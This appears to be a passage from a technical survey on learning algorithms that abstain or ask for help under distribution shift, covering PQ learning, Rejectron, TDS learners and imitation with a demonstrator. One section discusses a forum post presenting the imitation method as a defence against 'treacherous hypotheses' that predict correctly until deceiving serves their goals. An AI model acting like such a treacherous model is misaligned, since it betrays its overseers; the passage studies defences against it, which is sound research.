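*Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) studies learning of this kind from random examples. A reliable learner never gives a wrong answer, and a useful one rarely says "I don't know". These goals conflict for rectangles in many dimensions, which set a range for each feature. With 30 yes-or-no features there are about a billion possible inputs, and a rectangle can contain just one of them. If a million examples are all labelled 0, any unseen input could still be the one inside the rectangle.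 A reliable learner must therefore abstain on 99.9% of inputs if all are equally likely, and each extra feature doubles the number of examples needed to abstain less often. An ordinary PAC learner could answer 0 everywhere and would probably have very low error.

Rivest and Sloan avoid this problem with a teacher who breaks a complicated concept into simpler ones and teaches one per lesson. Each simple concept corresponds to one gate in a logical circuit. If a gate combines two of 30 values that the learner can already compute, there are 435 pairs and 16 ways to combine each, so the learner has fewer than 7,000 hypotheses to compare. But the teacher must already understand the concept well enough to break it down.

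### Unfamiliar inputs in a random stream

In practice, most inputs may come from a stable source, with unusual ones mixed in. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) models this as a game of T rounds. In each round, the input is either a random draw from P or one that an adversary inserts, and the learner isn't told which. The target belongs to a known class, and the learner sees the correct label after every round. Its error is the number of wrong answers plus the number of abstentions on inputs from P. Abstentions on inserted inputs don't count. The learner sees one input at a time, while some other methods need all the unlabelled test inputs in advance.

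If the learner knows P, it can do almost as well as if nobody inserted anything. For threshold rules, it can compute the probability that an input falls in the gap where the remaining hypotheses disagree. When an input does fall there, either label would shrink the gap from one side. The learner predicts the label that would leave the larger part, so every mistake at least halves the gap's probability. After 20 mistakes, that probability is below one in a million, and the learner then abstains on every input in the gap. In a million rounds, it makes at most 20 mistakes and on average at most one needless abstention, however many inputs the adversary inserts.

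This learner never has to decide whether an input was inserted, a judgment Goel and colleagues consider nearly impossible from a single example. For a class of VC dimension d, they replace the gap's probability with the probability that the remaining hypotheses can give several random inputs every combination of labels. Their bound on the total error is of order d² log T.

If P is unknown, the learner must estimate these probabilities from past inputs, some of which the adversary chose. Goel and colleagues solved this case for classes of VC dimension 1, with an error of order √(T log T). They also solved it for rectangles in d dimensions, where the bound is d times larger. When T is a million rounds, √(T log T) is about 3,700.

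Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, extended the result to every class of finite VC dimension d, provided the adversary fixes the inserted inputs in advance. Their algorithm combines many weak learners and, for any α between 0 and 1/3, can keep mistakes to order T^(3α) and needless abstentions to order d²T^(1−α), times a power of log T. With α = 1/4, both exponents are 3/4, and T^(3/4) is about 32,000 for a million rounds. However, the logarithmic factor in the abstention bound is about 80, so unless the hidden constant is small, the bound exceeds a million even for d = 1 and is useful only for longer streams. For an adversary who reacts to the learner, the paper covers linear classifiers and some other classes, but the general case is open.

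Yu and Blanchard also prove that some trade-off is unavoidable when P is unknown. There is a class of VC dimension 1 such that, for every learner and every α from 0 to 1, some adversary causes on average at least

T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 needless abstentions.

With T = 1,000,000 and α = 1/2, both powers equal 1,000, so the learner must expect about 31 mistakes or 500 needless abstentions. The table gives the result for other values of α.

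| α | Mistakes, at least | Or needless abstentions, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 500,000 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 15,800 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 5,000 |
| 1/2 | 31 | 500 |

According to the first row, a learner that keeps its expected number of mistakes below 0.03 on every stream must abstain needlessly in at least half the rounds on some stream. For classes of VC dimension 1, an algorithm by Goel and colleagues makes at most 2T^α mistakes and T^(1−α) log T needless abstentions, so the exponents in the lower bound cannot be improved. With α = 1/2 and T = 1,000,000, these limits are 2,000 mistakes and about 14,000 needless abstentions.

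### Acting on what the leading hypotheses support

The deletion rule doesn't work for a target that behaves randomly, since a single observation seldom rules out a hypothesis. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, replace deletion with Bayesian probabilities. In their setup, an imitator program chooses actions in place of a human demonstrator but can ask the demonstrator to choose. The environment never restarts, so one bad action can have permanent effects.

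The imitator gives each model of the demonstrator a prior probability and updates it whenever the demonstrator acts. It then ranks the models from most to least probable. A model counts as leading if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. For example, if four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and α is 0.05, the first three are leading.

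The imitator performs each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose three leading models give action A probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%, and action B the rest. The imitator then performs A with probability 50%, performs B with probability 30%, and asks with probability 20%. If the second model is correct, the demonstrator chooses A 60% of the time when asked, so A happens with a total probability of 50% + 12% = 62%, compared with 60% if the demonstrator always acted.

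As long as the correct model is among the leading ones, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be. If it asks the demonstrator with probability q, each action is at most 1 + q times as likely as under the demonstrator alone, so an action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero. These factors multiply over many steps, and 20 steps with q = 20% could make a bad sequence of actions up to 38 times as likely. The method's safety therefore depends on the leading models disagreeing less over time.

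Cohen and colleagues prove that it does decline. If the correct model has prior probability w, it stays among the leading models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. With k possible actions, the expected sum of q³ over all steps is at most s = kα⁻³(24/w + 12), which is finite, so q must shrink. Finally, let p be the probability that some bad event happens within t steps if the demonstrator always acts. The probability that it happens under the imitator while the correct model stays among the leading ones is at most

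t²s / (3 ln z − 3 ln ln(1 + z))³, where z = (t²s/27p)^(1/3).

This bound tends to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. Suppose w is 1/1,000 and α is 1/100,000, so that the correct model stays among the leading ones with probability at least 99%. With two actions, s is about 5 × 10¹⁹, and even for a single step the bound is below 1 only if p is smaller than about 10^(−1,500,000). The theorem is therefore useful for events that the demonstrator would never cause, but not for rare ones.

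The method did much better in a simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator compared about half a million models. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which required a recommendation, it asked an average of about 487 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs. One of the models was exactly right, as the theorems require. Cohen and colleagues call this requirement a main weakness, along with the need to choose α well below w when w is unknown.

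### Objections to the Bayesian version

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the paper, presents the method as a defence against treacherous hypotheses, which are models that predict correctly until a wrong prediction would serve their own goals. Under the consensus rule, one correct model among the leading ones is enough to block the wrong prediction.

The first reply to the post described a case in which this protection requires a very large number of questions. There are N equally likely hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, all N − 1 bad hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, one bad hypothesis recommends against the right action and the rest recommend it. In every decision, exactly one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. The learner cannot tell whether that hypothesis is the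 correct one, so it has to ask almost every time. The number of questions thus grows like 1/w, and w could be extremely small for a realistic model of a person.

The authors accepted the example but thought it unrealistic. They argued that a large share of the wrong models should fail at each early step. If each question eliminated half the hypotheses, 20 questions would narrow a million down to one.

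Another participant suggested a way to ask less often when the demonstrator is deterministic. Suppose the treacherous hypotheses have a combined prior probability of at most ε, and the correct one has at least δ. The learner answers if all remaining hypotheses agree, or if those supporting one answer outweigh those supporting the other by more than ε, which is more than the treacherous hypotheses could contribute. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is about log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 1/1,000 and δ = 1/100,000, this is roughly 110 instead of 100,000. But nobody knows ε or δ for a real system, and the first critic thought their ratio might be enormous.

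The critic also pointed out that training a neural network resembles a search for the single most probable hypothesis. It produces one network, with no alternatives to compare its answers against. Keeping and running many hypotheses would multiply the computation needed for each prediction. One suggestion in the discussion was to train a population of networks from different random starting points. However, such networks often make the same mistakes, as in the experiments on agreement, and nothing guarantees that any of them computes the target function.

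### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace agreement among hypotheses with similarity to past cases. In each round, an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action, or at least the mentor's own choice. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent never observes this probability. The agent's score is the product of these probabilities over all T rounds. A product is much stricter than an average. For example, a one-in-a-million risk per round leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million rounds.

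The aim is for the agent's total probability of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as T grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks falls to zero. The main assumption, local generalisation, resembles the smoothness assumption for targets. If the agent faces input x but takes the action the mentor would take at x′, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

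This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and we divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other is risky in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 (the most that L = 1 allows). Over a million rounds, an agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every agent whose rate of asking falls to zero can do this badly as the number of rounds T grows.

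Their positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy (its rule for choosing actions) belongs to a class the agent knows. This class must have either a finite VC dimension, with no region of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution, or a finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that must always answer. It is infinite for threshold rules on the numbers from 0 to 1.

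The algorithm has two parts. The first keeps a weighted list of policies that approximates the class, asks the mentor for help at random in a small share of rounds, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor. This limits how often the algorithm chooses a wrong action. The second looks, before each action, for a similar past input on which the mentor took the same action, and asks for help if none is close enough. Local generalisation then ensures that each remaining mistake carries only a small risk.

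For inputs with n features and a class of dimension d, the agent's expected shortfall compared with the mentor is of order

(dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T.

The number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), times factors that depend on the class and the range of the inputs. With one feature and a million rounds, the powers of T come to 0.01 for the shortfall and 100,000 for the questions. With ten features, they come to 0.52 and 720,000, and the shortfall's power of T would take 10⁴² rounds to fall to 0.01. The guarantee therefore mainly proves that such learning is possible in the long run.

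The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it offers no protection if the mentor would cause a catastrophe. It depends, too, on how the agent measures similarity. If a scan of COVID-damaged lungs is very close to a healthy scan by that measure but needs a different response, local generalisation can hold only with a very large L, which makes the bound too weak to be useful.

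## Abstaining with the help of unlabelled test inputs

The learners in the last section received inputs one at a time and asked for a label when unsure. Often nobody can supply labels that quickly, but the inputs arrive in batches. A hospital may have a week of scans on file, and a website can check the day's uploads overnight. A learner can use these unlabelled batches to decide where to abstain.

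An adversary who finds one image that a filter misclassifies can submit it 1,000 times. A filter that processes the whole batch, rather than each image separately, can detect 1,000 nearly identical images where the training data had few or none, and decline to classify any of them. A new disease can create a similar cluster without an adversary, by producing many similar scans that each look normal.

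### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues turned this idea into a model called PQ learning, after the two distributions. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which h will answer, and it abstains on all others. Two rates measure its performance:

err_Q = Pr[x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from Q,

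rej_P = Pr[x is not in S], with x drawn from P.

A PQ learner must keep the sum of the two rates at or below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P, every Q and every target f in a known class. The first rate, err_Q, is the share of all test inputs, including those the learner rejects, that it answers wrongly. If the learner answers only 10% of test inputs and err_Q is 1%, a tenth of its answers are wrong.

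The second rate counts rejections on P because no useful learner can promise few rejections on Q. If P and Q do not overlap, the two-function argument can apply to every test input, and the learner may have to reject them all. In general,

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + the total variation distance between P and Q.

This bound can be much too pessimistic. In an example adapted from Goldwasser and colleagues, the training data cover 100 mushroom species equally, and the test inputs come equally from nine of those species and one new one. The distance is 0.91, so the bound allows up to 91% of test inputs to be rejected. But a learner that rejects none of the familiar species rejects at most 10%, the share that comes from the new species.

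### Rejectron

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Choose a function h in the class that fits all the training examples.
2. Among the other functions that fit them all, find the rival that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If the rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which the two differ, and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer everything that remains.

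Suppose the class again consists of intervals, and the training data are 1,000 numbers between 0 and 100, all labelled 0. As in the last section, the deletion rule would abstain on every new number. Rejectron starts with "always 0" as h and takes a batch of 1,000 test numbers. Of these, 950 are spread out like the training numbers, and 50 lie between two neighbouring training numbers, 41.2 and 41.3.

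A rival that fits the training data contains no training numbers, so it must lie in a gap between two neighbouring training numbers. The best rival covers the crowded stretch and disagrees with h on 5% of the batch. Since this exceeds ε = 2%, Rejectron rejects that stretch. If no other gap contains more than nine test numbers, it then stops and answers 0 everywhere else. The true interval also lies in a single gap, so at most nine of its answers on the batch are wrong.

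If some training labels are 1, they show roughly where the interval is. For example, if the numbers labelled 1 run from 40 to 60 and the nearest numbers labelled 0 are 37 and 64, only the stretches from 37 to 40 and from 60 to 64 are uncertain. A learner that rejected both stretches would make no errors.

The proof for other classes is similar. The target fits the training data, so it is always among the possible rivals. If h were wrong on accepted inputs that made up more than a share ε of the batch, the target would be a rival that disagreed with h on those inputs, and Rejectron would not have stopped. This argument involves no probability, so it holds for every batch, including one written by an adversary who knows h, the target and the algorithm. DIS2 also searches for a rival classifier, but its guarantee depends on the assumption that the target would not disagree with h more than the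 rival does. For Rejectron, this can be proved because the target belongs to the class.

Each round of Rejectron removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Every rival agrees with h on the training inputs, so Rejectron never rejects a training input. A few rivals define the rejected region, and it contains none of the n training inputs, so it probably has low probability under P. For VC dimension d, the bound on rej_P is of order d/(nε), ignoring logarithms. A smaller ε lowers the bound on errors but raises the bound on rejections, and the two balance when ε is of order √(d/n).

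### The cost of an unknown test distribution

Ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, achieves an error of order d/n. Ignoring constants, for d = 10 and n = 100,000, d/n is 0.01% and √(d/n) is 1%, which is 100 times as much. With the theorem's constants and logarithms included and δ = 5%, Rejectron's bounds are about 10% for rejections on P and 20% for errors on Q.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no learner can improve on the order √(d/n). In their example, adapted to the same d and n, the target is 1 on ten unknown whole numbers between 1 and 2,828 and 0 on all others. P is uniform from 1 to 800,000, and Q is uniform from 1 to 2,828. The training data contain only about 12% of the numbers up to 2,828, which leaves roughly 2,500 unseen numbers and about nine unseen 1s. The learner has three options for the unseen numbers:

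- Reject them, which adds 2,500/800,000, or about 0.3%, to rej_P.
- Answer 0, which gives an error of 9/2,828, also about 0.3%.
- Answer 1, which is wrong almost every time.

More unlabelled test inputs would not help, since the learner could know Q exactly and still face the same choice.

The guarantee weakens further if no function in the class is perfect. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best function has an error rate of up to η on both distributions, no learner can always keep the sum of its error and rejection rates below √(η/8). For η = 1%, that is about 3.5%.

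### Experiments with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, to test a simple variant. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and built two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was ordinary lower-case letters. The other half of the first set was capitals. For the other half of the second set, they took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing one pixel in each copy by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels.

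They compared their method with SelectiveNet, a 2019 network that learns when to abstain but does not use unlabelled test inputs. The table gives SelectiveNet's results.

| Test images | Rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| Ordinary letters and capitals | 45.9% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary letters and repeated errors | 24.0% | 76.8% |

SelectiveNet did very well on the capitals but failed on the repeated errors. The 76.8% figure is too high for a set in which half the images are ordinary letters, so it probably refers only to the altered copies.

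The variant of Rejectron trained a second classifier to tell the training images from the test batch and rejected the images that looked most like the batch. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and had a low error rate on each test set. A user can measure the rejection rate on held-back training images, but needs test labels to measure the error rate. The variant also does less than the theory requires, because a simple classifier may be unable to separate a dense cluster of test inputs from the training inputs around it.

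Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using abstention as a substitute for representative data. A face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people might avoid errors on dark-skinned people by refusing to classify them, which can also be harmful.

### A fixed price for abstaining

In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) assign a fixed loss α to each abstention, which could represent the cost of asking a doctor, and a loss of 1 to each wrong answer. Their learner considers every function in the class that fits the training data and chooses where to abstain to minimize the largest possible loss on the batch. It can calculate this loss without knowing P, Q or f.

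In the interval example with α = 0.1, answering 0 everywhere could give a loss of 50, if the true interval covers the crowded stretch. Abstaining on those 50 numbers adds a loss of 5 and leaves at most nine errors, so the worst-case loss is 14. Abstaining on each of them with probability 82% lowers the worst case slightly, to 13.1, because the expected loss from abstaining is 4.1 and the expected number of errors is at most nine wherever the interval lies.

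On average over the samples, the cost per test input is at most

α × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d · log₂(3n)/n.

With d = 10, n = 100,000, α = 0.1 and a distance of 10%, this is 1% + 0.36%, or about 1.4%. The second term is the ordinary bound for learning without a shift, so not knowing P and Q adds almost nothing to the bound. If an adversary replaces some of the test inputs, the learner has nearly the same guarantee as if it knew which inputs were replaced and abstained only on those.

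This doesn't contradict the lower bound of order √(d/n), because Kalai and Kanade place no separate limit on rejections under P. In the example with 800,000 numbers, P and Q barely overlap, so the first term alone allows a loss of almost α per input.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

Rejectron repeatedly has to find the function in a class that makes the fewest mistakes on a set of labelled examples, which can take an impractical amount of computation even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan looked for faster algorithms in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023). Their learner, called a TDS learner, may reject the entire test set. It receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and either rejects or accepts and returns a classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must meet two conditions:

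- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error on Q is at most ε.
- Completeness: if P and Q are the same, it accepts.

If no function in the class is perfect, the usual soundness condition adds the joint error and the lowest training error to ε.

Early TDS learners checked whether products of a few features, such as x₁² or x₁x₂, had about the same average in the test set as under P. These averages determine the average of any polynomial with few factors per term. When P is a normal distribution, many simple rules lie between two such polynomials that are close together on average under P. If the product averages match, the two polynomials are also close together on the test inputs, so a polynomial fitted to the training labels works there too.

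Running time has been studied most for halfspaces, rules that answer 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* gives an efficient algorithm for boundaries through the origin, with error on the order of the joint error plus ε. For other boundaries and normally distributed training inputs, the known running time with d features is about d^(log 1/ε) if the target is a halfspace, and about d^(1/ε²) if it need not be. With 100 features and ε = 10%, ignoring constants in the exponents, that is about 40,000 steps in the first case and 10²⁰⁰ in the second.

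In *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) studied lower bounds for algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages. Stavropoulos explains that such algorithms essentially cannot avoid the exponent log(1/ε), even if the target is a halfspace. For the stricter goal of a small shift multiaccuracy error, he proves that the exponent must be at least of order 1/ε.

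### Tolerating a mild shift

Completeness doesn't require a TDS learner to accept a test set that differs slightly from the training data, and early TDS learners would often reject one. For a standard normal variable x, the average of x⁴ is 3. If one test input in 10,000 has x = 20, it adds 160,000/10,000 = 16 to this average. A learner that checks this average would then reject all 10,000 inputs because of one.

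In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) remove such outliers instead. Their algorithm looks for a polynomial whose square has a much larger average on the test set than under P. Where that polynomial is very large, nearly all the test inputs must be outliers, so the algorithm rejects that region and searches again. The resulting TDS learner accepts test sets whose total variation distance from the training distribution is of order ε. The same method gave the first PQ learners for halfspaces that run in time polynomial in the number of features for a fixed ε, provided the training inputs follow a standard distribution such as the normal.

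Even a test set without outliers can fail a comparison of averages. If the training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the test inputs from 0 to 1, every test input lies within the training range, but the average of x is 0 in training and 1/2 in the test set. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, therefore require only that certain averages on the accepted test inputs are not many times larger than in training. They calculate these averages separately for inputs that the classifier labels 1 and those it labels 0. Their PQ learner is much faster for several classes. For example, it handles any fixed number of halfspaces in polynomial time, at a fixed error and rejection rate, for a broad family of training distributions, including the normal.

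They also bound the error when no function is perfect. Suppose the best function for both distributions is wrong on 1% of inputs from each, and no function in the class has a lower training error. If the learner may reject a share η of training inputs, the error bound is 1% + 2%/η, plus a small ε. Letting it reject up to 10% of training inputs gives a bound of 21% plus ε, and lowering the 21% to 5% requires letting it reject up to half of them.

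### From rejecting a set to rejecting single inputs

Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (May 2026) that any efficient TDS learner that works for every training distribution can be turned into an efficient PQ learner. A TDS learner accepts or rejects a whole test set, whereas a PQ learner decides which inputs to reject, which seems much harder.

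If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier can answer everything. If it rejects, it has distinguished m inputs from Q from m inputs from P. Imagine replacing the inputs from P with inputs from Q one at a time. The probability of acceptance falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over m steps, so in at least one step a single input lowers it by about 1/m. This gives a test that distinguishes single inputs slightly better than chance. The algorithm uses such tests to divide the inputs into regions, and runs the TDS learner again within them until each region is of one of these kinds:

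- The TDS learner accepts, and its classifier answers there.
- Nearly all the inputs come from Q, and the algorithm rejects them.
- Nearly all the inputs come from P, so any answer adds little to the error on Q.

The conversion in the other direction was already known, so the two problems are equally hard up to a polynomial factor. Researchers already had strong evidence that PQ learning of halfspaces is intractable for arbitrary training distributions, and that evidence now applies to TDS learning too. The fast algorithms above avoid this hardness by assuming, for example, that the training inputs are normally distributed. Klivans, Patel and colleagues instead let the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set, and showed that it can then PQ-learn halfspaces efficiently for every P and Q.

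### Stopping when the dynamics change

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to programs that imitate an expert over many steps. Suppose a car's program learns from drives on dry roads, recorded with the steering commands, and will be used on icy roads. The only recordings available from icy roads are dashcam videos of expert drivers, without the commands. The program must rarely stop on dry roads, and on icy roads its expected cost before stopping must be at most ε higher than the expert's over the same steps.

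Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks one policy that fits the recorded drives and a few others, called validators, that also fit them. The car follows the first policy and stops as soon as any validator would act differently. With about 1/ρ validators, the car stops in time on all but a share ρ of the unlabelled drives, on average, whichever policy that fits the recorded drives is the expert's. Suppose 21 policies are drawn independently from the same distribution, and one is the expert's while the other 20 are validators. The car fails to stop in time only if the expert's policy disagrees with the car's before any validator does. By symmetry, this happens at most 1/21 of the time, which is less than 5%. The minimax theorem extends this result from a known distribution over experts to every possible expert.

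For a finite class of deterministic policies, the number of drives needed grows like the logarithm of the number of policies divided by ε². It does not depend on the length of a drive if the total loss per drive is bounded. Running Rejectron separately at every step would multiply the bound by the square of the number of steps, which is 10,000 for a drive of 100 steps. If the expert acts partly at random, any learner may need on the order of 1/ε³ labelled drives, even when each drive has only one step.

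The guarantee does not account for any harm after the car stops. It is useful if the car can pull over safely, but it does not cover the danger of stopping in the middle of a motorway. It also requires recordings of experts who have already driven in the new conditions.

### Shared conditions

These methods require the target function to stay the same, or nearly so, between training and use. An unlabelled batch cannot reveal a change in the target, such as a new legal definition of illegal images.

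The learner must also be given a class that contains a good hypothesis. If the class leaves out the target, Rejectron can stop while h is still wrong on much of the batch. If the class is too rich, some other hypothesis that fits the training data will disagree with h on every new input, and Rejectron will reject them all. For lung scans, it is hard to find a class that avoids both problems.

Finally, the learner must have the whole batch before it answers. A website can wait until evening to check the day's uploads, but a doctor with one urgent scan has a batch of one. With a batch of one, Rejectron abstains whenever any rival disagrees with h, as the deletion rule does.
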